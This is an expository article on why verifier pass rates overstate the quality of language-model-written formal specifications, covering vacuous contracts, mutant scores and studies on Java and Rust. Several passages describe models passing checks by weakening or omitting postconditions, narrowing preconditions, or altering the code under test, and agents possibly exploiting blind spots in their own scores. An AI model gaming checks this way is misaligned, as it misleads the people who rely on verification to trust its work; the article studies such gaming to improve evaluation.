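# Pass Rate as a Misleading Measure of AI-Written Specifications, and Proxy Metrics in AI Evaluation

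## What a specification is and what passing a check shows

A formal specification is a precise statement of what a program must do, in a notation that a tool can check. Once engineers have shown that a program meets its specification, they can reason about the specification instead of the program, which is usually longer. The practice is decades old and has succeeded mostly in a few kinds of software. Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist*, an essay from a company that does formal verification for clients, names compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and small operating-system kernels. The essay argues that nobody has a coherent formal specification for a web browser or the PDF format, and that perhaps nobody could write one today.

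Large language models now write specifications in addition to programs and proofs. Researchers usually evaluate these specifications by their pass rate, the share that a checking tool accepts. The tool compares a specification with a program, but it doesn't compare either one with what the user wanted. Lahiri (2024) points out in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* that no algorithm could guarantee that match, because the user's intent exists only in informal language. A specification that requires nothing agrees with every program, so it raises the pass rate as much as a good one does. The same problem arises wherever evaluators of AI systems use a convenient score in place of a quality that is harder to measure, from coding benchmarks to human votes on chatbot answers.

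### Contracts, invariants and the tools that check them

Many of the specifications that language models write are contracts. A contract covers one function, a piece of a program that takes inputs and returns a result. The precondition states which inputs the function must handle, and the postcondition states what must be true of the result. Prevosto's *ACSL Mini-Tutorial*, an introduction to a specification language for C programs, describes the pair as a bargain in which the caller guarantees the precondition and the function guarantees the postcondition in exchange. If the caller passes a forbidden input, the bug is in the calling code, but if the function returns a wrong result on an allowed input, the bug is in the function. In several specification languages, the precondition starts with the keyword `requires` and the postcondition with `ensures`. A contract without a `requires` line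 usually allows every input.

An invariant is a property that must hold in every state a system can reach. Prevosto's example is a program that always keeps a list in decreasing order, so that other code can find the largest element without searching. Invariants suit systems that keep running, such as databases and network protocols, which may have no single result to describe. Programmers also write loop invariants, which are facts that stay true on each pass through a loop. These are mostly steps in a proof, whereas the contract states what the program is meant to do.

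Either a verifier or a model checker does the checking. A verifier tries to prove that a program satisfies its specification for all allowed inputs. It translates the program and the contract into logical formulas and passes them to an automatic solver. A test, by contrast, covers one input at a time, which is why Galois calls a test case a limited, partial specification. A model checker works on a model of a system, often a simplified one. It searches the states the model can reach for one that breaks a property and, if it finds one, prints the steps that lead there. Acceptance means the verifier or model checker reports no error.

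A rejection is harder to interpret than an acceptance. A verifier may fail because the program breaks the contract, because the solver ran out of time, or because the proof lacked an intermediate step. In *VerusEval*, a study of contracts for Rust programs, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) therefore do not conclude from a failed proof attempt that the claim is false. A pass rate can thus also undercount good specifications when proofs are hard to find. The more serious error concerns acceptance, and it can be stated exactly in notation from the 1960s.

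### The Hoare triple and vacuity

In 1969 the computer scientist Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, introduced a way to tie a program to the conditions before and after it. Modern authors write it {P} C {Q}, where P is the precondition, C the program and Q the postcondition. (Hoare himself put the braces around the program.) The triple holds if the following is true:

> For every input I: if I satisfies P, and C started on I stops with output O, then O satisfies Q.

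A verifier that accepts a contract has proved a triple of this form. The triple is an if-then statement, so it is false only if P allows an input on which C stops with an output that violates Q. If no such input can exist, the triple holds whatever C does.

If P is false for every input, the "if" part is never true, so the triple holds for every program, including one that prints nonsense or deletes files. If Q is true of every output, no output can violate it, so the triple again holds for every program. A specification that every program satisfies in this way is vacuous. *Design by Contract*, a set of lecture slides by Gotshalks, explains the two cases as job offers. An employee whose contract has the precondition "false" never has to work, because the conditions for starting work are never met. With the postcondition "true", the employee has to do something, but anything will satisfy the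 employer.

Model checking has the same problem. If a model mistakenly never lets a request arrive, the property "whenever a request arrives, a reply follows" passes, but the result gives no information about replies. Hardware engineers were dealing with such vacuous passes in the 1990s.

Hoare himself pointed out one more gap in the triple, which is that it can hold even if the program never stops. One of his examples divides x by y by repeated subtraction, looping while y is at most the remainder. If y is 0, the loop runs forever and the triple still holds. Modern tools often close this gap by requiring a separate proof that the program terminates. They cannot close the other two gaps in the same way, because an always-false precondition and an always-true postcondition are both legitimate formulas.

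### Five contracts for one function

Few contracts are completely empty. Most weak ones catch some errors and miss others, and a function small enough to check by hand is the easiest place to see it. Let max(a, b) return the larger of two integers. A correct program returns a if a is greater than b, and otherwise returns b. Write r for the result. Here are five contracts for it:

- Contract 0: `ensures true`.
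- Contract 1: ensures r ≥ a and r ≥ b.
- Contract 2: ensures r ≥ a and r ≥ b, and also that r = a or r = b.
- Contract 3: requires a < b, ensures r = b.
- Contract 4: `requires false`, with any postcondition.

The correct program satisfies all five contracts. It returns a if a > b, and b otherwise. In both cases the result is at least as large as both inputs and equal to one of them, so contract 2 holds. Contract 1 also holds because it is the first half of contract 2. Contract 3 covers inputs with a < b, for which the program returns b, as the postcondition requires. Contracts 0 and 4 hold trivially.

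We can test contracts on four buggy programs. The first always returns a, the second returns the minimum, the third returns the maximum plus 1, and the fourth is right except when the inputs are equal, when it returns a − 1. A contract exposes a bug if some allowed input makes the buggy program return a result that violates the postcondition. Two pairs of inputs are enough to check every case.

When a = 2 and b = 5, the right answer is 5. The program that returns a and the minimum program both give 2, the plus-1 program gives 6, and the program with the bug on equal inputs correctly gives 5. When a = b = 4, the right answer is 4, but that last program gives 3.

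Contract 1 rejects the two results of 2, because 2 is less than 5, and the result of 3, because 3 is less than 4. It accepts the 6, and would accept that program's result for any other inputs, because the maximum plus 1 is always at least as large as both inputs. Contract 2 rejects those three results and also the 6, because 6 is neither 2 nor 5. Contract 3 requires a result of 5 for the inputs 2 and 5, so it rejects 2, 2 and 6. But its precondition excludes equal inputs, so the program that errs only on equal inputs passes. Contract 0 permits every result and contract 4 permits no input, so neither exposes any errors.

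| Contract | Correct program | Returns a | Returns minimum | Returns maximum + 1 | Returns a − 1 if a = b | Bugs exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: ensures true | passes | missed | missed | missed | missed | 0 |
| 1: at least a and at least b | passes | exposed | exposed | missed | exposed | 3 |
| 2: contract 1, and equal to a or b | passes | exposed | exposed | exposed | exposed | 4 |
| 3: only if a < b, result is b | passes | exposed | exposed | exposed | missed | 3 |
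| 4: requires false | passes | missed | missed | missed | missed | 0 |

The pass rate is five out of five, but the contracts expose the bug in only ten of the twenty contract-bug pairs. Contracts 1 and 3 expose the same number of bugs but need different repairs. Contract 1 needs a stronger postcondition, and contract 3 needs a precondition that allows more inputs.

The four bugs are also a mild test. According to a University of Washington lecture slide, a program returning |a| + |b| satisfies contract 1, so a passing program could return 7 for 2 and 5. Prevosto gives a similar example in C, a function that must put the smaller of two stored numbers first. If the postcondition requires only that the first number end up no greater than the second, a program can overwrite both with zero and pass. Even contract 2, which fully determines the return value of max, allows a C function to change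 other parts of memory unless another clause forbids it.

The counts assume the unbounded integers of mathematics. Hoare discusses a toy computer that can represent only 0, 1, 2 and 3. If its arithmetic wraps around, 3 plus 1 is 0. The plus-1 program then returns 0 for the inputs 3 and 1, so it fails contract 1 after all.

All five contracts pass because contract 2 passes and the other four are weaker versions of it. Under Hoare's rules of consequence, a proved triple remains a theorem if its postcondition is replaced with a weaker one or its precondition with a narrower one. Dropping the second half of contract 2's postcondition gives contract 1, and dropping the rest gives contract 0. Restricting contract 2 to inputs with a < b leaves b as the only permitted result, which gives contract 3, and restricting the inputs further until none are left gives contract 4. A pass rate therefore cannot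 penalise either kind of weakening.

### Counting what a specification catches

The pass rate goes by several names. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026), a study of contracts for Java methods, reports it as the "Verification Rate". Many systems generate a specification, run the checker, and pass any error messages back to the language model for repair. This loop converges when the checker no longer reports an error. Given the correct program for max, any of the five contracts would end the loop on the first round.

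To find out more, evaluators test specifications against mutants. A mutant is a copy of a program, or of its output, with a small deliberate error, and a good specification should reject it. The four buggy versions of max can serve as program mutants. Lahiri used output mutants to test contracts in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. One task was to find the elements that two arrays share. For [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10], the answer is 4 and 5. The language model GPT-4 wrote a contract that required every element of the result to occur in both arrays, with no duplicates. When Lahiri replaced the right answer with 6 alone, the contract rejected it, but it accepted 4 alone and 5 alone because it didn't require the result to include all the shared elements. The contract scored 0.6, although the people who built the dataset had labelled it a strong specification.

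Mutants are artificial, whereas known-bug recall uses errors that people have made and documented. It is the share of a fixed set of such bugs that a specification exposes while still accepting the corrected code. If the four max bugs were a documented set, the five contracts would score 0, 75, 100, 75 and 0 per cent. The score depends on which bugs are in the set: without the bug on equal inputs, contract 3 would reach 100 per cent and its gap would not show.

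The condition about corrected code excludes specifications that expose bugs but also reject correct programs. For example, a contract that allows every input and ensures r = b exposes all four bugs, but it also rejects the correct program, which returns 5 for the inputs 5 and 2 where the contract requires 2. When a specification rejects correct code or correct behaviour, this is called a false alarm. Without the condition, `ensures false` would count as a perfect bug detector for any program that returns a result. Sometimes an apparent false alarm comes from an error in the tests. Lahiri found contracts that seemed to reject right answers, and traced the problem to copying errors in the tests, one of which gave the cube of 5 as 25.

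Anyone who goes on to the research papers should watch two words. "Sound" and "complete" have opposite meanings in different papers, as the terms for the two virtues of a postcondition show:

| | Accepts all right behaviour | Rejects all wrong behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | complete | sound |
| Misu and colleagues | correct | complete |
| Lahiri | correct, or sound | complete |

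Wang and colleagues would call `ensures true` complete, while Misu and colleagues would give it a completeness score of zero. To avoid this conflict, we can call a specification weak if it accepts some wrong behaviour and over-strict if it rejects some correct behaviour. A contract can be both. If the postcondition of max were r > a, it would reject the correct result 5 for the inputs 5 and 2, and accept the wrong result 100 for the inputs 2 and 5. Logicians call a precondition strong when it allows few inputs, but a strong precondition makes for a weak contract. In contract 3, for example, any result is acceptable when a is greater than or equal to b.

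Judging whether behaviour is correct also requires a standard. Some evaluators use test cases with known answers, and others use a reference specification, usually written by people, which they treat as correct. Either standard can contain mistakes.

### Weak proxies and degraded proxies

A proxy metric is a quantity that people measure in place of the quality they care about. The pass rate is a proxy for how well a specification captures what the program should do. Lahiri's mutant score is a better proxy, and he reports that it agreed with the human labels for the large majority of the 64 contracts his tool could check. The labels are also a proxy, since the contract for shared elements received the top label despite having a gap. Nobody can measure the quality directly, so a proxy's usefulness depends on how closely it tracks the quality and whether it will continue to do so.

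Some proxies track their target poorly even before anyone tries to raise the score. The five contracts for max are an example. Nobody tuned them to pass the verifier, yet its verdict still doesn't distinguish the best contract from the empty ones.

Other proxies track what they stand for reasonably closely at first, then less closely because someone optimises the score. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop tracking what it measured once people make it a target. The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary targets in the 1970s. It can happen without dishonesty, since a team that picks the prompt with the highest pass rate is optimising, and so is a repair loop that runs until the checker accepts. Researchers who train language models against learned scores of answer quality have fitted curves to the decline.

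An invented example shows the difference between a weak proxy and degradation. A language model writes 100 contracts in one attempt each. The verifier accepts 50, of which 40 are good and 10 are weak, so the pass rate is 50 per cent and 80 per cent of accepted contracts are good. The team then adds a repair loop for the 50 rejected contracts. In 10 cases the model finds the real mistake and fixes it. In the other 40 it deletes the clause that caused the error, or narrows the precondition until the error goes away. All 100 contracts now pass, which doubles the pass rate. The number of good contracts has risen only from 40 to 50, and the share of accepted contracts that are good has fallen to 50 per cent. The first 10 weak contracts are the result of a weak proxy, and the 40 added by the loop are the result of degradation.

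The final pass rate would be 100 per cent under either explanation. To show that a proxy has degraded, an evaluator needs independent measures of quality from before and after the optimisation, or a comparison between systems that optimised the score and systems that did not. The remedy for a weak proxy is a better measure. A degraded proxy may still work for systems that never optimised against it, and evaluators can protect it by keeping part of the test out of the optimisation loop.

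## Java contracts that verify and say little

Java programmers can attach a contract to a method (Java's word for a function) by writing it in a special comment above the code. They write the contract in the Java Modeling Language (JML), and a verifier called OpenJML checks the method against it. Several research groups have had language models write JML and have mostly reported pass rates. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *SpecGen*, explicitly treat every specification that passes as correct. By that count, their system, also called SpecGen, succeeded on 279 of 385 programs.

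Misu and colleagues examined what such counts include. They posted their study as *VeriAct* in April 2026 and revised it that October with stricter scores and updated figures. They compared five ways of producing contracts. Two are older tools that use no language model. Houdini generates many candidate clauses from templates, such as x < y, and deletes those that the verifier refutes. Daikon runs the program, records its variables' values and proposes rules that fit them. The other three prompt a language model and pass the verifier's error messages back to it. They are SpecGen; AutoSpec, which splits a program into components and requests a specification for each; and the prompts of FormalBench, a benchmark that Le-Cong, Le and Murray introduced in *Can LLMs Reason About Program Semantics?* (2025).

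The team ran eleven prompts from these three approaches on six models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and CodeLlama-34B. They used the 120 Java methods in SpecGenBench, which Ma and colleagues had assembled, and 662 methods from FormalBench. They renamed every class "Solution" and every method "solve" so that the models couldn't infer what the code does from a name like BinarySearch. With the two older tools, this made 136 runs.

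### What the pass rate counted

OpenJML accepted 14,936 of the resulting specifications, of which 3,395 (22.7 per cent) had no postcondition. A contract without an `ensures` line permits every result, as `ensures true` does for max. In 1,888 of these 3,395 cases, the model had returned a plain Java program with no JML.

OpenJML checks even a program with no contract for possible crashes, such as reading past the end of an array, and passes it if it can rule them out. With AutoSpec's simplest prompt, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B achieved a pass rate of 38.5 per cent on FormalBench, but all 255 accepted outputs were programs without contracts. The best language-model configuration that did write contracts reached 37.6 per cent.

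In 840 cases, or 5.6 per cent, the model had changed the code, for example by renaming the class or rewriting the body of the method. Changing the code can remove a mismatch just as changing the contract can. The two groups overlap and together make up 25.7 per cent of the accepted specifications.

The frequency of these defects depends heavily on the approach. About a third of the accepted outputs from SpecGen and AutoSpec lacked a postcondition, compared with 2.6 per cent for the FormalBench prompts. SpecGen altered the code most often, in 11.3 per cent of cases. A short script can detect both defects by searching for an `ensures` line and comparing the code with the original. Contracts that have a postcondition and leave the code unchanged are harder to judge.

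### One contract with two faults

A language model wrote one such contract for a method called `changeCase`. The method takes one character. It turns a small letter into a capital and a capital into a small letter, and returns any other character unchanged. With c for the input and r for the result, the contract reads:

- requires 'A' ≤ c ≤ 'z'
- ensures that if 'a' ≤ c ≤ 'z', then 'A' ≤ r ≤ 'Z'

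Java compares characters by their numeric codes. Digits and "+" come before the capital letters, a few symbols such as the underscore come between the capitals and the lowercase letters, and "~" comes after "z".

OpenJML accepts this contract because the method never violates it, but the postcondition is too weak. For the input "a", the contract permits any uppercase letter, although only "A" is correct. For an input that isn't a lowercase letter, it permits any result. A program that turned every lowercase letter into "Q" and everything else into a question mark would also pass.

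The precondition, by contrast, is too strict. It excludes digits, spaces, "+" and "~", all of which the method handles correctly, so a bug that affected only digits would go unnoticed even if the postcondition were perfect. The contract needs a stronger `ensures` clause and a weaker `requires` clause, but OpenJML's output doesn't point to either repair because there is no error to report.

### Testing a contract on faulty programs

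Le-Cong and colleagues had already gone beyond acceptance with a measure called the Completeness Rate, or CR. It uses program mutants. A tool named Major plants small faults in the method, and the verifier checks the contract against each faulty copy:

> CR = (mutants for which the verifier returns anything other than "ok") / (all mutants)

Major produces 33 mutants of `changeCase`. Misu and colleagues computed the rate for four versions of the contract, which works out to these numbers of mutants:

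| Contract for `changeCase` | CR | Mutants counted as detected |
|---|---|---|
| Empty (`ensures true`) | 0.09 | 3 |
| The model's contract | 0.36 | 12 |
| The model's contract without its precondition | 0.39 | 13 |
| Exact postcondition for every case | 0.94 | 31 |

CR ranks the contracts in the right order, with a wide gap between the empty contract and the exact one, but it is much less useful to a model that has to repair its contract. Deleting the narrow precondition fully fixes one of the two faults, yet CR rises by only one mutant. Even that mutant fails for an unrelated reason, because OpenJML cannot prove a range check in the mutated code. The same kind of failure gives the empty contract its CR of 0.09, although an empty contract cannot reject anything.

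The exact contract cannot reach 1.0 either, because two of the 33 mutants behave like the original method. A model that revised the contract until it scored 1.0 would never stop. If a revision made the postcondition wrong, the contract would no longer verify on the original code, and CR would be undefined.

CR counts every outcome other than "ok" as a detection, including timeouts. Misu and colleagues examined the detections for 55 specifications and found that only 27 per cent came from a postcondition that rejected the mutant. Timeouts made up 32 per cent, and other verification failures in the mutated code made up 40 per cent.

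Averaging CR over verified specifications alone also lets a model that rarely succeeds score highly. In the FormalBench results, CodeLlama-34B has a completeness of 100 per cent and a success rate of 0.1 per cent. FormalBench has 700 methods, so the perfect score rests on about one contract. When Le-Cong and colleagues added worked examples to the prompt, the same model's success rate rose to 5.3 per cent, but its completeness fell to 60.3 per cent even though it had become better at the task. The benchmark reports both numbers side by side, so readers who compare them can see the problem.

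### Four scores for two clauses

Spec-Harness, the alternative that Misu and colleagues built, scores the precondition and the postcondition separately. It starts from test cases, which are inputs paired with the outputs that the reference method produces. For each check it builds a stub, a tiny program in which fixed values replace the body of the method. OpenJML then only has to decide whether a clause holds for those values. Lahiri had tested postconditions on altered outputs in a similar way. Spec-Harness adds the precondition, and gives four scores between 0 and 1:

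| Score | Share of | Repair if the score is low |
|---|---|---|
| PostCorr | right outputs that the postcondition accepts | loosen the postcondition |
| PostComp | wrong outputs that the postcondition rejects | tighten the postcondition |
| PreCorr | valid inputs that the precondition allows | loosen the precondition |
| PreComp | inputs that make the method fail, and that the precondition excludes | tighten the precondition |

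A clause accepts the values if OpenJML proves that it holds for them, and rejects them if OpenJML proves its negation. If OpenJML can prove neither, perhaps because time runs out, the check is undecided and does not count toward the score. The earlier version of the study treated any failure to prove the clause as a rejection, so timeouts counted as detections, as they do in CR.

A small invented test suite illustrates the scores for `changeCase`. Its inputs are a, q, M, + and ~, and the correct outputs are A, Q, m, + and ~. The model's postcondition accepts all five pairs, so PostCorr is 1. The wrong outputs are the characters just before and after each correct output in numeric order, ten in all. The postcondition rejects only "@" for the input a, because "@" isn't a capital, so PostComp is 0.1. The precondition allows a, q and M but excludes + and ~, so PreCorr is 0.6. PreComp doesn't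 apply, since no character makes this method fail. The low PostComp and PreCorr point to the two repairs the contract needs, a stricter postcondition and a looser precondition.

No single score is reliable, because `ensures true` gets a perfect PostCorr and `ensures false` gets a perfect PostComp. Misu and colleagues therefore check whether a specification scores at least 0.75 on both. They give a specification zero on every score if it has no postcondition or comes with altered code.

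### From first place to last

Only 35.6 per cent of the accepted specifications reached 0.75 on both scores. Another 18.9 per cent had a perfect PostCorr but a PostComp below 0.25, so they were true of the method but ruled out very little.

The ranking of the approaches also changed. In the table below, each pair of figures gives SpecGenBench first and FormalBench second. The pass rates come from each approach's best configuration, while the last column pools all of that approach's accepted specifications.

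| Approach | Best pass rate | Accepted specifications that reach 0.75 on both scores |
|---|---|---|
| Houdini | 94% and 67% | 2% and 0% |
| SpecGen | 68% and 37% | 44% and 29% |
| FormalBench prompts | 64% and 38% | 64% and 42% |
| AutoSpec | 59% and 30% | 41% and 25% |
| Daikon | 28% and 24% | 6% and 11% |

Houdini has the best pass rate on both benchmarks and the worst contracts, because it keeps every candidate clause that the verifier has not refuted. The method's code can refute a postcondition by returning a result that violates it, but only a caller can refute a precondition, by passing an input that it forbids. The benchmark methods have no callers, so contradictory preconditions such as x < y and x > y both survive. No input satisfies both, so the contract amounts to `requires false` and OpenJML accepts it whatever the postcondition. In 90.7 per cent of Houdini's accepted specifications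 that had a postcondition, the precondition excluded every valid input.

In *Houdini, an Annotation Assistant for ESC/Java*, Flanagan and Leino (2000) applied the tool to whole programs, where callers refute many bad preconditions. They never meant it to work on isolated methods. Houdini deliberately adds `requires false` to nearly every routine, and if the clause survives, the programmer learns that nothing calls that routine. They judged the tool by how many of an older verifier's warnings it removed. On one 2,000-line program, warnings fell from 252 to 41.

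Flanagan and Leino also note that the procedure ends with the largest set of candidates that the verifier cannot refute. When a method has no callers, the largest set of preconditions is also the one that allows the fewest inputs.

Daikon's contracts are weak for a different reason. They summarise the runs the tool observed. For a method that returns the absolute value of a number, a typical postcondition requires that, for three inputs from those runs, the result is one of the outputs recorded for them. The postcondition is true, but it does not constrain the result for any other input.

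OpenJML has an option, called a feasibility check, that would expose many of Houdini's empty contracts. According to OpenJML's documentation, it can detect contradictory preconditions. The check is slow, so it is off by default, and the command that Misu and colleagues used for their pass rates did not switch it on. It would be easy to add to any pass rate, but it only tests whether at least one input satisfies the preconditions, so the contract for `changeCase` would pass it, as would `ensures true`.

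The verifier's settings matter in other ways too. Misu and colleagues counted 113 passes for Houdini on the same 120 methods where Ma and colleagues, using a different Java setup, had counted 42. Ma and colleagues also asked 15 doctoral students to rate the contracts from 1 to 5. Houdini and Daikon received 2.32, SpecGen 4.54 and human-written contracts 4.83. So the students had already noticed how little the older tools' contracts contained.

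### Optimising prompts for acceptance

A bad prompt could be the reason that specifications pass verification but are low in quality. To test whether a better prompt would help, Misu and colleagues used GEPA, a method in which a language model reads failed attempts and rewrites the prompt. According to the earlier version of their study, GEPA optimized a score that gave a specification 1 point if OpenJML accepted it, 0.3 for a single verification error, 0.1 for several, and 0 for a syntax error. Under this rule, a program with no contract earns the full point whenever OpenJML accepts it.

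The gains in that version were small. The weakest prompt's pass rate rose from 39.8 to 46.6 per cent on SpecGenBench, but only from 17.8 to 18.6 per cent on FormalBench. The rate for a prompt that broke the task into steps hardly changed on either benchmark. The October revision concludes that no optimised prompt had a higher pass rate than the best hand-written one.

Misu and colleagues did not apply the four scores to the optimised prompts in the revision. The experiment therefore shows a ceiling on acceptance, but not whether the extra passes came from better contracts or emptier ones. Rewriting a prompt is also milder optimisation pressure than reinforcement learning on specification rewards, which changes the model itself.

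### Giving the scores to coding agents

The team then gave three coding agents a command that runs Spec-Harness and returns the four scores. The agents were Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the team's own VeriAct. Each agent attempted 120 methods from each benchmark twice, once with only the verifier and once with the scores as well, and had ten tool calls per method. The team told the agents to submit once PostCorr and PostComp reached 0.75. The final scoring used test cases that the agents had never seen, and a contract counted only if it also verified.

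| Agent and benchmark | Pass rate, without and with the scores | Methods whose contract reaches 0.75 on both, without and with the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, SpecGenBench | 86% → 74% | 52% → 62% |
| Codex, SpecGenBench | 88% → 88% | 60% → 75% |
| VeriAct, SpecGenBench | 90% → 88% | 57% → 63% |
| Claude Code, FormalBench | 68% → 45% | 23% → 28% |
| Codex, FormalBench | 74% → 69% | 25% → 41% |
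| VeriAct, FormalBench | 87% → 68% | 25% → 28% |

The share of adequate contracts rose in all six comparisons, while the pass rate fell in five and stayed level in one. Someone who saw only the pass rates would conclude that the feedback did harm. The evidence of improvement is solid for Codex on both benchmarks and for Claude Code on SpecGenBench. In the other three comparisons, the gain is small enough to be due to chance.

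Acceptance fell partly because stronger postconditions are harder to prove and the agents had few attempts. In 37 cases, Claude Code submitted a contract that met the target on the four scores but did not verify. Some of those contracts may have been correct. Among the FormalBench contracts that did verify, the share that reached the threshold rose from 34 to 61 per cent for Claude Code and from 34 to 59 per cent for Codex. With the feedback, each method took 1.4 to 2.2 times as long.

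### How closely the scores match human judgement

PostCorr and PostComp are also proxies. Misu and colleagues checked whether each specification scored at least 0.75 on both, then compared this combined verdict with the judgement of human raters. The two agreed on 67 of 100 specifications. A coin toss would agree on about 50, so the verdict is informative about quality but unreliable for any single contract.

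In one comparison, CR correlated better than PostComp with human ratings of completeness, at 0.72 against 0.45 for the 55 specifications where CR had a value. The other 45 did not verify under FormalBench's settings for OpenJML. Le-Cong and colleagues had also found good agreement between CR and human judgments in a smaller sample of 20 specifications, where CR averaged 0.91 for those their annotators called complete and 0.77 for the rest. CR, the older measure, may therefore be better for ranking finished contracts, even though most of its detections happen for the wrong reason. The advantage of the four scores is that an agent can use them to see which clause to change, and in which direction.

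Several known errors affect the scores. Some good contracts score too low because OpenJML's arithmetic, as configured for the study, ignores overflow and rounding, and because the stubs cannot represent a method that modifies an array in place. Other contracts score too high because altered outputs do not expose a postcondition that merely lists every result a small domain allows. Spec-Harness also leaves out clauses about which parts of memory a method may change and what happens when it throws an exception. In the large comparison, each specification was checked against only five test cases and the wrong outputs derived from them. These small artificial errors may differ from the bugs that programmers make.

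A narrower limitation of the agent experiment is that the agents worked towards PostCorr and PostComp, the same two scores used to measure their improvement. Fresh test cases guard against an agent fitting its contract to particular examples, but not against an agent exploiting a blind spot in the scores, because the final scoring has the same blind spot.

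## Rust contracts: how much verifier acceptance reveals

Test cases like those in Spec-Harness cover only the inputs someone chose. If a reference contract exists, an evaluator can also use a verifier to check whether the generated contract is equivalent to it for every input. Wang and colleagues used both methods in VerusEval, their study of Rust contracts. They ran every check on the same contracts, so their results show how well verifier acceptance predicts quality and how much better the alternatives are.

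The study uses 762 small tasks, each consisting of a program and a reference contract that the verifier, Verus, accepts. Four systems (AlphaVerus, AutoVerus, StarVerus and VeruSAGE) wrote a new contract for each program, along with the proof steps Verus needs. Between them they used five language models, with and without worked examples in the prompt. The 18 configurations produced 13,716 files, of which Verus accepted 7,134, a pass rate of 52 per cent. Wang and colleagues excluded 53 accepted files that lacked the task's function and examined the other 7,081.

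### Three ways to flag a contract

In the first check, Verus tries to prove that the contract is vacuous, meaning that its precondition is always false or its postcondition is always true.

The second check uses 11,641 cases with known answers. Each case is an input with its correct output, an input with a wrong output, or an invalid input that the contract should exclude. To pass a wrong-output case, the contract has to allow the input and reject the output, so it can't pass by using a narrow precondition to exclude the input.

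The third check compares the generated contract with the reference. Verus tries to prove four implications:

| Implication | What the generated contract does if the implication is false |
|---|---|
| 1. It allows every input that the reference allows | Excludes inputs it should cover |
| 2. It permits only outputs that the reference permits | Lets wrong outputs through |
| 3. It allows only inputs that the reference allows | Covers more inputs than the reference |
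| 4. It permits every output that the reference permits | Guarantees more than the reference |

If Verus proves all four, the two contracts are equivalent. If it proves the first two, the generated contract is at least as strong as the reference.

One of the tasks, `min_sublist`, takes a nonempty collection of lists and returns a shortest one. A model wrote a contract that required the result to have the minimum length but did not require it to come from the collection. For the lists [1, 2] and [3], the right answer is [3], but the contract also permits [9]. Verus accepts the contract because the program always returns a list of the minimum length. The contract isn't vacuous, since it rules out results of the wrong length.

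The comparison reveals the gap at implication 2, because [9] satisfies the generated postcondition but violates the reference. Test cases reveal it only if they include a wrong output of the right length, such as [9]. The wrong output [1, 2] would not reveal it, because the contract already rejects that list for its length.

### Evidence in favour of acceptance

Acceptance does predict quality to some extent. Wang and colleagues compared the accepted files with 1,774 that had valid syntax and types but failed at the proof. Verus proved 46.8 per cent of the accepted contracts equivalent to the reference, against 14.5 per cent of those that failed, and 69.4 per cent at least as strong as the reference, against 37.9 per cent. Kendall's tau between acceptance and equivalence is about 0.26, where 0 means no association and 1 means perfect association. If all that is known about two contracts is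 that Verus accepted one and not the other, the accepted one is the better choice.

The solver may explain part of the association. Verus uses the same solver to check the program against the contract and to compare the contract with the reference, so a correct contract with difficult formulas could fail both checks. Wang and colleagues tested a narrow version of this worry by removing 76 files whose contracts Verus had reported as ill-formed, and the association with equivalence hardly changed.

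### Flags on more than half of the accepted contracts

Of the 7,081 accepted contracts, 2,995 (42.3 per cent) passed all three checks. At least one check flagged 3,790 (53.5 per cent). The remaining 296 were not flagged, but at least one of their checks did not finish.

Few of the flagged contracts were vacuous. The first check flagged 104, or 1.5 per cent of the accepted Rust contracts, whereas 22.7 per cent of the accepted Java specifications had no postcondition. The test cases flagged 1,672 contracts, and the comparison flagged 3,765, including nearly all of those 1,672.

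Some of these flags are stronger evidence of a fault than others. A failed test case usually supplies a counterexample, a specific input or output on which the contract and the reference disagree. A failed implication shows only that Verus did not find a proof, and one may still exist. Of the flagged contracts, 44.7 per cent had a counterexample or a proof of vacuity, while 55 per cent had only failed proof attempts. There is therefore firm evidence of a fault in about 24 per cent of all accepted contracts, and another 29 per cent are suspect.

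The form of the implications adds to the suspicion because they compare postconditions on all inputs, including those that both contracts exclude. Suppose two contracts for max both require a ≤ b. One ensures that the result is b, and the other that it is the larger of the two inputs. They agree on every input they allow. But for the excluded inputs a = 5 and b = 2, the first postcondition permits only 2 and the second only 5, so implications 2 and 4 both fail. Wang and colleagues chose this form because each failure then points to a single clause.

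If the references are right, 42.3 per cent is therefore closer to a minimum for the share of good contracts than to an estimate of it. The pass rate still overstates quality, since the firm evidence alone rules out almost a quarter of the contracts that passed.

### Ranking systems and models by pass rate

In VerusEval, pass rates overestimated some systems more than others. Researchers often use pass rates to compare systems, and an overestimate would do little harm to those comparisons if it were the same for every system. The table gives three comparisons in which every prompt included worked examples. Its quality figures include contracts that Verus did not accept.

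| Comparison, higher pass rate first | Pass rates | Quality of the contracts |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVerus and StarVerus, both with GPT-4o | 77.0% and 73.4% | Postcondition provably always true in 12.6% and 0.4% |
| StarVerus and VeruSAGE, both with Qwen-Coder | 20.6 points apart | Shares proved equivalent within 0.5 points |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner and Llama, both in StarVerus | 88.6% and 64.6% | No clear difference in equivalence |

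AutoVerus passed more often than StarVerus despite its many empty postconditions, or perhaps partly because of them. DeepSeek-Reasoner's lead over Llama probably has a different cause. To pass, a model must write valid Verus code and a proof as well as a contract, and the models rank in the same order on pass rate as on valid syntax and types. A model can be much better at writing valid code and proofs without being any better at identifying what the program is for.

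Pass rate did not always mislead. In the other two comparisons between systems, the system with the higher pass rate also did better on most quality measures. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised the pass rate of all five models in StarVerus by 17 to 38 points and improved most quality measures.

The systems' exact order is uncertain. Wang and colleagues include members of the team that built StarVerus, and they had to adapt the other three systems to this task. Each configuration also wrote only one contract per task, so a second run could change a gap as small as the 3.6 points between AutoVerus and StarVerus.

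### Good specifications that the prover cannot establish

A pass rate also errs in the opposite direction. In the failed files, 14.5 per cent of the contracts (about 257) were equivalent to the reference, but a pass rate counts them all as failures.

This error grows when proofs are harder to find. In Rocq, a proof assistant, someone usually has to write a proof that the tool then checks. Yang, Li and colleagues used language models to write these proofs in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026). They wrote specifications by hand for the 164 short Python problems in the HumanEval benchmark, and at first tried to prove that the reference programs satisfied them. These proofs were so complex that the models failed even when the specification was correct.

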